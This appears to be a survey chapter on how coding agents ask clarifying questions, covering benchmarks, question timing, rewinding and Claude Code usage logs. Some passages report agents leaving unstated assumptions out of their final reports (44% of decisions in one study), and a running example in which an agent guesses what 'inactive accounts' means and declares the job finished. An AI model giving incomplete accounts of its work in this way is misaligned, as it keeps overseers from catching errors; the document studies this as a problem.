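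The methods so far rely on a model to judge whether something is missing. ClarifyGPT (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compares programs instead. According to *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model writes several programs from the same instruction and runs them on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, it uses the difference to write a question.

For "inactive accounts", two of the programs might be:

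```
program A: inactive if last login was over 365 days ago
program B: inactive if last purchase was over 365 days ago

input:     last login 400 days ago, last purchase 20 days ago
A returns: inactive
B returns: active
```

The question follows from the input: "A customer last logged in 400 days ago, but their order renewed 20 days ago. Is that account inactive?" In the run where the agent guessed, this customer's complaint revealed the mistake. The owner can answer the question without understanding database tables.

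The method finds the gap only if at least one program uses purchases. Suppose the model writes such a program one time in ten. If it writes five programs, all of them will use the login date 59% of the time, and the method will not produce a question. With twenty programs, it still misses the gap 12% of the time.

In Pu and colleagues' terms, comparing programs should reveal a "divergent" detail but may miss an "outcome-critical" one, because if every attempt fails from the same wrong assumption, the programs will not differ on that detail.

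Programs can also disagree because one of them has a bug, in which case the owner gets a question about something the instruction already settled. Fang and colleagues designed CONTRA to filter out such questions. It works like this:

1. The model lists possible questions over several rounds, sometimes seeing its earlier list and sometimes starting afresh. It stops after two rounds that add nothing new, or at a set limit.
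2. For each question, it writes two plausible answers that differ only on that point.
3. It discards questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour, and questions the instruction already answers. For the latter, it has to cite the text that settles the matter.
4. It writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for that answer agree on it.
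5. It keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.
6. It asks one question at a time and reviews the remaining ones after each reply, because one answer may make another question unnecessary.

For "inactive", the three login programs would classify the example customer as inactive and the three purchase programs would classify the customer as active, so the question is kept. A bug in one program can't produce this result alone, because the other two in its group would outvote it. Comparing programs by their answers also solves the problem of the rare reading, provided the model generates the purchase reading in the first step.

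Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on ClarifyCodeBench, a set of programming tasks that Fang and several of the same co-authors had published a few months earlier. It has 419 incomplete tasks, each with a list of the questions an agent should ask, and 80 complete ones. An agent may ask up to five questions per task. GPT-4o decides by a majority of three votes whether each question matches one on the list. Any question about a complete task counts against precision. A second score also rewards asking the important questions early.

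These are averages across agents running on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model decides for itself | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Intent agent (Ask or Assume) | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

ClarifyGPT found more of the listed questions than the other two baselines, but about five in six of its questions weren't on the list or repeated one already covered. The intent agent found fewer than a quarter of the listed questions, despite its strong results on SWE-bench Verified. Some details have little effect on whether a program passes its tests, so an agent can miss many of them and still succeed. The benchmark also counts useful questions as needless if they aren't on its list.

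The better questions hardly improved the programs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, CONTRA's programs passed the tests on 57.3% of incomplete tasks, compared with 56.1% when the model chose its own questions. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA reached 64.6% and ClarifyGPT 64.0%. On a few hundred tasks, these differences amount to two to five programs, which could easily be chance. The models may have guessed many of the missing details correctly, or the tests may not have checked them. Fang and colleagues don't report how the agents did with no questions or with complete requirements, so we can't tell how much asking questions could have helped.

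Step 5 also treats all differences in behaviour alike. A question about whether an account becomes inactive after 365 or 366 days would pass the test, because the answer changes the output for a few accounts, but it's hardly worth an interruption. CONTRA needs an estimate of the loss from a wrong guess before it can apply the break-even rule.

The method takes a lot of compute because each surviving candidate requires six programs. A lighter version tests a question only when it's next in line to be asked, which reduced the number of checks by 66% to 96%. Question quality changed little for three of the models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 fell from 50.5% to 35.7%.

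Fang and colleagues also turned CONTRA into a plugin for Claude Code that lists the agent's decisions after the work is done. One process extracts decisions from the agent's final report, and another reviews the request and the code changes without seeing that report. On 40 small tasks from six Python projects, the plugin listed 262 decisions. The agent's report had left out 116 of them (44%), and the independent review had missed another 89. When the agent mentioned a decision, it said what the instruction had left open in only 4% of cases without the plugin, and in 60% with it.

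A report like this reveals the agent's unstated assumptions, but only after the agent has built on them. In the accounts example, it would help if the owner read it before the nightly job ran.

### Checking whether the files hold the answer

An agent needs to ask about a gap in its instructions only if it can't fill the gap another way. In Ambig-SWE, the Claude Sonnet models explored the project first and then asked about what they couldn't find, averaging about four questions per issue. Qwen 3 Coder and Deepseek-v2 asked straight away, including about details they could have found in the code. Ambig-SWE estimated how much the agents learned by measuring how far the answers shifted a numerical representation of the task's text. Qwen averaged six questions, 50% more than Sonnet 4, but learned only slightly more by this measure (0.179 against 0.171).

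Reading the files first can also lead an agent to guess. In HiL-Bench's code tasks, exploration often led agents to a plausible but wrong implementation, which they adopted instead of asking. In the accounts example, the last-login column could lead to the same mistake, because it shows how the code could select inactive accounts but not whether the owner wants it to. An agent therefore has to distinguish a file that records the owner's decision, such as the settings file with the one-year period, from one that only makes it easier to guess.

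*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) makes this choice an explicit step. The agent lists several interpretations of the user's goal and considers what it would do under each. If its uncertainty comes from not knowing which one the user meant, it asks the user. If it would still be uncertain after the user explained the goal, it consults its tools. Otherwise it acts. In the deletion example, the agent would ask the owner what "inactive" means and check the database to see whether it permits deletion.

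CONTRA's requirement to cite the text that settles a question serves the same purpose for the instruction itself. Without that step, precision with GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2% to 26.5%. Before forwarding a question, a harness could similarly require the agent to name the files it searched and the closest thing to an answer it found.

A request may leave a detail open because the user has no preference about it. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, and asks when the rating reaches a set threshold. The agent is instructed to consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option. That is a sensible test for choices such as a function's name, but a fixed threshold again doesn't account for how much a wrong choice would matter.

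### Training a model to ask

Training can change a model's judgment itself, while instructions and extra agents change how the model uses it. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to write questions for a separate coding agent. To find out which missing details matter, they first derived six categories from 112 vague GitHub issues: error information, expected behaviour, implementation details, external references, steps to reproduce the problem, and software versions.

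They then removed different combinations of these categories from complete issues and ran an agent on 700 of the resulting issues. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They estimated each category's contribution using Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among the factors behind it. Error information contributed the most, followed by implementation details, though the margins of error overlap. The paper's text and table differ on whether people most often omit error information or expected behaviour, so its claim that people tend to omit the less important details is uncertain.

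In training, another model graded each set of questions in four stages. A set that failed a stage earned nothing from that stage or the later ones.

1. Does the issue already contain the answers?
2. Are the questions specific to this issue, or would they fit any bug report?
3. Could the user answer them? The grader checked whether the answers were in the complete issue.
4. Do they concern the categories that matter most?

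On 250 incomplete issues, the results were:

| Source of questions | Issues resolved | Questions per issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Trained 8B model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Complete issue | 41.6% | – |

The trained model closed 75% of the performance gap between asking no questions and having the complete issue, and GPT-5 closed 69%. That difference is only three issues, but the trained model is small and asked 41% fewer questions. It also sometimes asked nothing, as on one issue where GPT-5 nano asked only questions that the text already answered and GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer.

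Without the third stage of grading, the trained model resolved only 24.4%, barely more than with no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do active harm. Their own figures make this doubtful, because GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable just as rarely and it still resolved 29.6%. Even with full training, only 37% of the model's questions were answerable. A real owner would probably find a message tiresome if most of its questions were unanswerable or redundant.

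The trained model's questions suit bug reports. 26% of them were about error information, compared with 10% for GPT-5. A request such as "remove inactive accounts" involves no error, and the main thing to clarify is the expected behaviour, which the training weighted fifth out of six. A team that mostly asks for new features would need to measure its own priorities before training a model this way.

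Trinh and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3 32B, on HiL-Bench tasks. It earned 0.3 points for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, with a bonus at the end for the share of blockers it had found. Without the bonus, a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, so the rewards set the model's threshold for interrupting people. Precision, recall and pass rates all rose. A model trained only on database queries also asked better questions about code, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of typical gaps, although each test used only 30 tasks.

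### Counting questions or counting turns

Benchmarks also differ in what they count as a burden on the user. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, made 750 short programming problems ambiguous in three ways each, by removing the goal, removing technical conditions, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. A script holds prepared answers and releases one when the agent asks about the right subject. ClarEval's main scores are:

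- Key question coverage, the share of the important unknowns about the user's intent that the agent asked about.
- Missing premises recall, the share of missing technical conditions it had obtained by the end.
- Average turns to clarify, the average turn at which it obtained them.

A combined score gives full credit for a condition the agent obtains in the first turn, 0.63 for one obtained in the second and 0.5 for one obtained in the third.

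Across several turns, GPT-5-Coder obtained 95% of the missing conditions, at turn 1.5 on average. Claude Opus 4.1 obtained 93%, at turn 1.9, and Qwen2.5-Coder obtained 64%, at turn 2.4. GPT-5-Coder tended to ask its questions in one message, whereas Qwen asked about one thing, waited for the reply and only then identified something else it needed.

These recall figures are far higher than HiL-Bench's, but ClarEval's tasks make it easier for an agent to tell that it should ask. Every task is ambiguous from the start, and the agents' instructions encouraged them to clarify. ClarEval also doesn't penalise needless questions in the same message, so an agent can raise its score by asking many at once. ClarifyCodeBench and HiL-Bench both penalise needless questions, and ClarifyCodeBench also tests whether an agent refrains from asking when a task is fully specified.

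ClarEval has also been cited for the claim that vague words are the hardest kind of gap. Without clarification, GPT-4o's programs were correct 6.7% of the time when the problem contained a vague term, 9.8% when the goal was missing and 10.4% when conditions were missing, compared with 89% for the clarified problems. The three low percentages match 11, 16 and 17 correct programs out of 164, the size of one of the two problem sets ClarEval draws on. The differences among the three kinds of gap could therefore be due to chance, though the drop from 89% is too large for that.

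### A question the owner can answer quickly

"Could you clarify what you mean by inactive accounts?" is a broad question. The owner has to guess what the agent finds unclear, and might reply "people who've stopped using us", which fits both meanings. A narrow question states the options and what each would do:

> Which accounts should the nightly job archive?
>
> (a) Accounts with no login for a year, including those of customers whose orders still renew every month
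>
> (b) Accounts with no purchase for a year, including those of people who still visit
>
> (c) Something else (please describe)

Stating the consequences of each option matters as much as listing the options. An owner who reads only "no login" and "no purchase" may choose "no login" without remembering that some customers never need to log in.

The experiments support asking narrow questions about things the user can see. In Ambig-SWE, Llama 3.1 70B asked general questions such as "Are there any existing workarounds?" and got the least information. Deepseek-v2 asked about implementation details that users often couldn't provide. *Asking What Matters* found that answerable questions request something concrete from the user: a precise value, a small amount of material, or an action they can perform. "Which Python version?" is answerable, unlike "What is the optimal version?" Likewise, a shop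 owner can say what should happen to a customer's order history when the account is deleted, but not whether the database should delete orders along with the account.

In one CONTRA example, an agent working on Requests, a widely used Python library, was asked to "Add Brotli decoding support" (Brotli is a compression format). The agent's change also advertised any other format that an underlying library supported. Fang and colleagues reduce this to the narrow question of whether the feature should enable Brotli alone or leave the list of formats to the underlying library.

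A list of options can leave out the right answer and steer the person towards one of those offered. CONTRA can also miss the right answer because it considers only two answers to each question. A busy owner may accept the agent's recommendation simply because it's there, and in the checkpoint record for "inactive accounts" the recommendation was wrong. None of these experiments can measure steering, because their simulated users answer from a fixed specification, so a recommendation can't change their answers.

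A free-text option helps someone who already knows that the list is incomplete. Someone who hasn't thought about the matter may do better with concrete cases, such as the input on which the two programs disagreed. The agent can describe two customers, without offering any definition, and ask whether the job should archive each of them:

| Possible meaning of "inactive" | Last login 400 days ago, last purchase 20 days ago | Last login 10 days ago, last purchase two years ago |
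| --- | --- | --- |
| No login for a year | Archive | Keep |
| No purchase for a year | Keep | Archive |
| Neither a login nor a purchase for a year | Keep | Keep |
| Either no login or no purchase for a year | Archive | Archive |

Two quick answers distinguish four definitions, two of which weren't on the original list. The owner in the example would keep the first customer and archive the second, which fits only "no purchase for a year". These answers still wouldn't reveal an exception for wholesale customers, so the agent should state the rule it has inferred and let the owner correct it.

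The cases can also serve as tests. Because the owner supplies the expected results, these tests will fail if the code uses the wrong definition, unlike tests the agent wrote from its own guess.

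## Experiments on when in the run the answer arrives

Even a well-worded question may get a late answer. If the harness has paused the run, the delay adds hours, but the agent builds nothing on a guess while it waits. If the agent has kept working, the answer arrives when the program is already half finished. Gulati and colleagues' commitment model predicts that answers lose value as dependent work piles up, and they ran the main experiment measuring that loss.

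### Supplying the missing fact at a fixed point

The experiment used 84 of the tasks that Pu and colleagues had made incomplete by deleting details: 36 from MCP-Atlas (tool use), 30 from TheAgentCompany (office work) and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro (code repair). Gulati and colleagues switched off the agent's question tool and supplied the missing fact at a point they chose. This let them measure the value of an answer separately from the agent's ability to notice that it needs one.

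For each model and task, they first ran the agent with complete instructions and counted its actions, where an action is one tool call or one message. They then ran it with incomplete instructions and supplied the missing fact after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of that number. If the complete run took 40 actions, the 30% message arrived at action 12. The message was worded as an afterthought, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." In two more conditions, the agent either had complete instructions from the start or never received the missing fact. With three attempts per condition, this came to more than 6,000 runs. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash ran on all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 ran only on MCP-Atlas.

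The experiment measures delay in agent actions rather than hours. If a checkpoint pauses the run for two hours while the owner is in a meeting, the agent takes no actions in that time, so the answer doesn't count as late. The conditions with later answers are closer to a harness that sends a question and lets the agent keep working, or to an owner who notices the misreading halfway through the run.

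The scores are pass@3, the share of model-task pairs in which at least one of three attempts succeeds. This is higher than the success rate an owner would see from a single run. If each attempt independently had a 40% chance of success, pass@3 would be about 78%.

| Missing information | Pairs | Complete | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
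| Tool use: goal | 18 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Tool use: input | 28 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Code: goal | 21 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Code: constraint | 31 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Code: input | 24 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Code: context | 12 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

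On tool-use tasks, an early answer about the goal helped nearly as much as complete instructions, but by 70% of the run it no longer helped. These runs were only 6 to 20 actions long, so "10%" means the first or second action and "30%" means somewhere between the first and the sixth. In one task, the user wanted a CSV file for a spreadsheet, but the models produced JSON when they weren't told the format. When they were told halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

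The results for code repair differed from those for tool use. Agents that got an answer about the goal 90% of the way through the run still scored well above agents that got no answer, and they kept about 63% of the gain from an answer at 10%. With answers about input information, they kept about 32%. Gulati and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that goal answers would lose value fastest. A likely reason for the difference from tool use is that a coding agent can still edit its files late in the run, and that it spends its early actions reading, which stays useful whatever the answer is.

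On the office tasks, agents passed only 20% of the goal pairs, 29% of the input pairs and none of the constraint pairs, even with complete instructions. With pass rates this low, the timing of the answer could make little difference, so these tasks add little evidence about its effect.

### Late answers compared with no answer

Gulati and colleagues claim in their abstract that putting off any kind of clarification past the middle of the run "degrades performance below never asking at all". Their coding results contradict this for goal, constraint and input information. Runs given any one of these 70% or 90% of the way through scored higher than runs given no answer.

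Other results give the claim some support. On tool use, input answers given 90% of the way through the run scored 0.25 against 0.33, a difference of about two pairs out of 28. Gulati and colleagues also describe a budget report whose instructions didn't say that all figures must be in thousands. Agents that learned this halfway through tried to rescale what they had already written, and sometimes introduced rounding errors that left their partial scores lower than if they had never been told. A late answer can therefore do harm, but the claim does not hold as a general rule in the paper's own results.

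The value of a late answer in coding is much less certain, partly because some code-repair tasks took only one action when the instructions were complete. All five conditions deliver the message at action 1 in these tasks, so the "90%" column includes answers that weren't late. Gulati and colleagues don't say how many such tasks there were. Suppose that late answers were useless wherever there was a real delay, and that the one-action tasks otherwise resembled the rest. One-action tasks would then have to make up about 63% of the goal pairs, 48% of the constraint pairs or 32% of the input pairs to produce the scores in that column. The 63% share seems unlikely, but 32% is possible.

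The pair counts also don't match. Eighteen variants and three models make 54 pairs, but the four coding rows total 88, even though Gulati and colleagues write that they assigned each pair to only one kind of information. Counting variants with two missing details under both headings would explain nearly all of the excess. If they did this, the rows overlap and don't isolate the effect of one kind of answer.

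The context row is based on four variants and is too noisy to use. Agents passed 8 of 12 pairs with complete instructions, 9 with no answer and 11 with most of the late answers. More information shouldn't make an agent worse, and Gulati and colleagues attribute the reversal to chance. They add that a short separate message may stand out more than the same fact inside a long instruction, which could also explain why early answers about goals and inputs scored higher than complete instructions. That would inflate the scores for runs with answers relative to the "complete" column, but a real checkpoint would have the same advantage, since its answer also arrives as a short separate message.

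The messages could have made answers look less useful than they are. The agent hadn't asked for the fact and had no list of the work that depended on it, whereas an agent at a checkpoint has just described the decision it faces. A few messages were also barely intelligible. One said the user was looking at the last month of 2022 and then added, "Also, 0.50."

A significance test found a reliable benefit only when the answer arrived by 30% of the way through the run and supplied a goal or constraint detail that agents had always failed without. With so few pairs, the lack of a significant result later in the run doesn't show that late answers are useless. Gulati and colleagues also report that the models agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.87 on the office tasks (1 would be perfect agreement), and conclude that timing effects depend mostly on the task. But they correlated the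 scores themselves, which will agree if the models do badly on the same tasks, even if timing has no effect. The agreement was strongest on the benchmark where timing hardly mattered.

### Work wasted while waiting

A second measure counts wasted actions, which are those an agent took before the answer arrived but didn't take when it had complete instructions. On code repair, the average rose from 0.7 wasted actions when the answer came 10% of the way through the run to 4.3 at 30%, 5.0 at 50%, 8.3 at 70% and 10.4 at 90%. As a share of all actions taken before the answer, wasted actions rose from zero to 21.7% on the office tasks and from 38.4% to 52.9% on tool use.

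These are upper limits, because some of the "wasted" actions taught the agent something. For example, an agent that didn't know which table held the customer records listed the tables and inspected their columns until it found the right one. An agent that knew the table would have skipped the search, but the search partly made up for not having the answer.

The measure reflects wasted work that pass@3 does not. A coding agent that gets its answer 90% of the way through a run may still succeed, but somebody has to pay for ten or so unnecessary actions and review changes that the agent revised midway. For "inactive accounts", those changes might still include the rule that deletes orders along with accounts, which is unused once the job archives accounts instead.

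### When models choose to ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 office-task sessions with the question tool switched on, 100 for each of three models. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the run and Sonnet halfway through. Sonnet never asked more than one question per session, while GPT-5.2 averaged 1.7 in the sessions where it asked any.

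The models decided when to ask, but they were warned that the task "may be missing critical information" and told to use the question tool for missing details. This encouragement makes Gemini's rate of zero more striking than it would be in an ordinary session, and the other two models' rates are probably higher than an owner would see.

These questions may not have come too late. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks within the best window for any kind of information, but they also place GPT-5.2's average inside the window for inputs. On the office tasks, the forced answers showed no reliable loss from waiting. An agent also sometimes has to work for a while before it can see a gap, as Trinh and colleagues found with their planted blockers. Sonnet succeeded in 11% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, although Sonnet asked less often and later, so the timing of questions doesn't explain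 the difference.

All three models have been superseded. SWE-Clar tested newer ones, but its main experiment required them to finish asking questions before they wrote any code. Its results therefore show when models stop asking, but not when they would choose to start.

### When clients mention their requirements

SWE-Clar includes timing data from people. Li and colleagues based their tasks on recorded conversations between Upwork clients and freelancers, and noted when each requirement missing from the original request first came up. On average, 69.2% of these requirements came up in the first quarter of the period between the first message and the last.

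This favours asking many questions at the start, but nearly a third of the later requirements came up after that, even though the client was dealing with a human professional. The timing is approximate because it is measured in calendar time and the messages don't show when the freelancer began to build. If a conversation continued for months after delivery, its first quarter could contain most of the work.

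Asking early also worked better for the agents. Luna and Flash passed fewer tasks when they could go back and forth between questions and code, keeping what they had already written, than when they asked everything first:

| Model | Passed, no questions | Passed, questions during coding | Passed, questions before coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 26% | 49% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 13% | 39% |

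Asking during coding recovered 29% of the gap between Luna's results with no questions and with complete requirements, roughly half of what an early interview recovered. For Flash it recovered 12%, roughly a quarter of what an early interview did. Asking during coding was still better than not asking, which is further evidence against the rule that late answers do harm. The early interview also did better in a task-by-task comparison. Luna passed 30 tasks only with the early interview and 7 only with questions during coding, and Flash passed 29 and 3.

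The agents that asked during coding also understood the requirements less well, scoring 13 points lower for Luna and 22 for Flash on the separate quiz about what the client wanted. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent lost track of which requirement was current because old assumptions, new answers and code revisions got mixed up in the conversation. But agents that can ask at any time may also ask less or start coding sooner, and the comparison doesn't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show what would happen if a thorough interview were followed by a checkpoint for whatever the interview missed, which is probably how a careful team would use both.

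### Old assumptions after a correction

A chat experiment from Meta supports the idea that a model's first interpretation of a request continues to affect its work after the user clarifies. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, gave two Gemini 2.5 models the same information in different orders. When the clarification came before the ambiguous request, the Pro model succeeded on 50.0% of tasks and the Flash model on 55.4%. When the ambiguous request came first, so that the model could interpret it before seeing the clarification, success fell to 42.8% for Pro and 45.7% for Flash.

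Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the final answers for traces of the abandoned interpretation. Coding tasks scored 0.256, compared with 0.125 for writing. Lin and colleagues argue that this is because a writer can fix a wrong assumption in one sentence, whereas in code it spreads to interfaces, data definitions and the order in which things happen. They report that explicitly rolling back the earlier interpretation reduced the traces. The tasks were short dialogues without tools, so there were no failing tests or error messages to reveal a wrong assumption, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded its own answers as well as Flash's.

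*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises restarting from an up-to-date specification once corrections stop changing what the agent does. Signs of this include the agent continuing to edit files it chose under the old plan, or explaining a new failure by an assumption the user has already corrected. A restart also throws away sound work and some of what the agent had learned, which rewinding to a snapshot is meant to avoid.

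### Experiments on rewinding

In Gulati and colleagues' experiment, the agent always keeps its mistaken work when the answer arrives. If the agent could rewind that work perfectly, an answer 90% of the way through the run would help as much as one at 10%. Compared with leaving the work in place, rewinding could therefore raise the code-repair score by at most 15 points for goals, 13 for constraints and 25 for inputs, before allowing for noise. For tool-use goals, it could add at most 39 points.

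The closest test in coding is in *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that saves the project folder and the conversation before every decision the model makes. The agent can choose an earlier point to return to, and it keeps a note on what went wrong. In the main experiment, the agent submits its work on an engineering task, and an automatic checker describes the first requirement the work fails. The agent tries again until it passes or has failed the same requirement five times in a row.

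They took 50 runs that had got stuck in this way and continued each one twice from the same state, with the same prompt to try a different approach. Agents that simply carried on rescued 8% of the runs, and agents that could rewind rescued 30%.

In one task that shows why, the agent had to repair Astropy, an astronomy library, and catalogue a set of image files, six of which were deliberately broken for testing. In all three versions of the run, the agent first chose a wrong setting, and the cataloguing program overwrote the broken files with valid ones. The agent that carried on tried to recreate the broken files, but their contents no longer matched. The agent that started over after each failure got the files back but lost its finished repairs, and failed 26 times. The agent that rewound to just before the cataloguing step kept the repairs, recovered the files and passed.

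Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, using GPT-5.4 on 82 tasks:

| After a failed submission | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| Carry on without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Rewind files and conversation, keep a note | 87.8% |
| Rewind files and conversation, no note | 51.2% |
| Rewind files only, keep a note | 65.9% |
| Rewind conversation only, keep a note | 43.9% |

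Rewinding the conversation without the files was worse than not rewinding. In the accounts example, the rewound conversation would show no code written yet, while the login-based function and the altered database rules would still be in the project. A harness that offers rewinding should therefore restore the conversation and files together. Rewinding without a note was also worse than not rewinding, presumably because the agent repeated its mistake. An owner's answer might partly replace the note, since it makes clear which interpretation to drop.

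The size of the gain depends on the tasks. Zhuang and colleagues built this benchmark themselves, using tasks that suit rewinding because the order of steps matters and routine operations destroy information. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, rewinding raised the completion rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%, while restarting from scratch lowered it to 70.8%. AgentRewind does not restore anything outside the project folder.

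*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit outside coding from combining a rewind with notes. On simulated science experiments, an agent succeeded 69.4% of the time with rewinding alone, 70.5% with notes alone and 76.8% with both. The notes keep facts about the environment and leave out claims about the current state, which the rewind has made false. After rewinding the accounts run, such notes would keep "the database rejects deleting accounts that have orders" and leave out "the function is finished". Poorly aimed rewinding can also do harm. With the same model, an older method that rewound about three times per task succeeded 53.5% of the time, compared with 67.9% for an agent with no recovery method.

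The choice of snapshot matters because, as *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out, a technically sound snapshot can still contain a plan based on outdated assumptions. Files saved just before the agent's first edit would be clean, but the conversation saved with them might already include the decision to use login dates. *CUA-Master* (2026), a system for collecting training data from agents that operate a computer, estimates the earliest step at which a run went wrong and restores the last good snapshot before it. In *SetupX* (2026), which prepares code projects to run, the agent can roll back several attempted fixes at once, because a fix may seem to work and cause a conflict only several steps later. Choosing a snapshot is easier when the answer to a checkpoint question arrives late, because the harness can record when the question arose.

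In *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model finds the step where a failed run probably went wrong, rewrites the message or plan at that point and restarts the run from there. This turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts at two sets of research and web tasks into successes. The method is similar to inserting the owner's answer at the point where the agent guessed, except that a model has to work out what the correction should be.

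None of these experiments has a coding agent return to a snapshot and then receive a person's answer about what they want, and no published test appears to do this. AgentRewind's feedback comes from automatic checks, and its agents mostly recover from errors in carrying out a task, not from misreading it. The main benefit claimed for resuming from a saved state is that an answer can replace a wrong assumption without losing the sound work around it, and that claim is still untested.

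Gulati and colleagues' setup would need only small changes to test whether snapshots help when an answer arrives late. At 50% or 90% of the run, one copy of the agent would get the missing fact and keep its work. A second would get the fact after returning to a snapshot from before the first edit that depended on it. A third would start again with complete instructions. If the second copy did no better than the first, restoring a snapshot would add little. If it did no better than the third, a harness could simply start over.

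## Evidence from real users: usage logs and studies of interruption

Unlike most simulated users, real people answer late, change their minds and have other work to do. Logs of ordinary coding sessions show how often agents ask people questions. Studies of interrupted work, most of which predate coding agents, give some idea of how answering affects people.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

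The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic analysed 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions to see how often Claude stopped to ask a question and how often the user interrupted it. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the sessions, including how complex each user's goal was. For privacy reasons, its researchers couldn't read the sessions to check the results.

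The unit of measurement is a turn, which starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. These figures therefore mostly describe people sitting at the keyboard and provide little evidence about an owner who has gone to a meeting.

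On more complex goals, Claude asked more questions and people interrupted it more, but the questions increased faster. Claude asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest. On the most complex goals, it also asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to a summary of the findings reposted by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals. Secondary accounts put those rates at 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions. These figures fit the ratio but are unconfirmed, because the text of the study doesn't state them.

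Anthropic also grouped the reasons, using 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
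| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request passwords, tokens or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude's stops were plainly about an unclear request. Another 35% offered a choice. Some of these would also be clarification questions, such as whether to archive or delete, but others would be technical choices that an owner has no view on. Clarification questions were therefore at most 48% of the stops. Another 44% were requests for test results, access or approval. If the comparison with interruptions counts all these stops, it overstates how often Claude asked people what they wanted.

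New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that people interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users still left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Experience may not be the only cause of these differences, since experienced users may have been attempting harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who disliked the tool probably gave up long before their 750th session.

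Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions could mean the agent needed less correction or that people were checking less. The higher success rate supports the first explanation, but Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. Claude could easily count the "inactive accounts" run as a success, since the agent reported it had finished and every test passed.

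### What the logs leave out

The run in which the agent guessed what "inactive" meant would appear in these logs as a turn with no question and no interruption, just like a run in which the instruction was clear and the agent did what the owner wanted. A count of questions therefore can't show how many mistakes agents made without asking.

The logs also don't show whether a question was needed, which someone could learn only by running the same task again without the question. They don't show whether the answer was right either, because a mistaken answer looks like any other until the software fails. Anthropic says that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the count.

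Anthropic also has a stake in the result. It was studying its own product, it trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and it recommends that other developers do the same. Outsiders can't check the classifications against the sessions, so data from other sources is important.

### Logs collected outside the company

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. They found that agents "rarely stop to ask users for clarification", even though the longest turns lasted almost an hour. This needn't contradict Anthropic's findings, especially as about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. Users interrupted only 4.5% of turns, so an agent could ask for clarification more often than users interrupt and still ask rarely.

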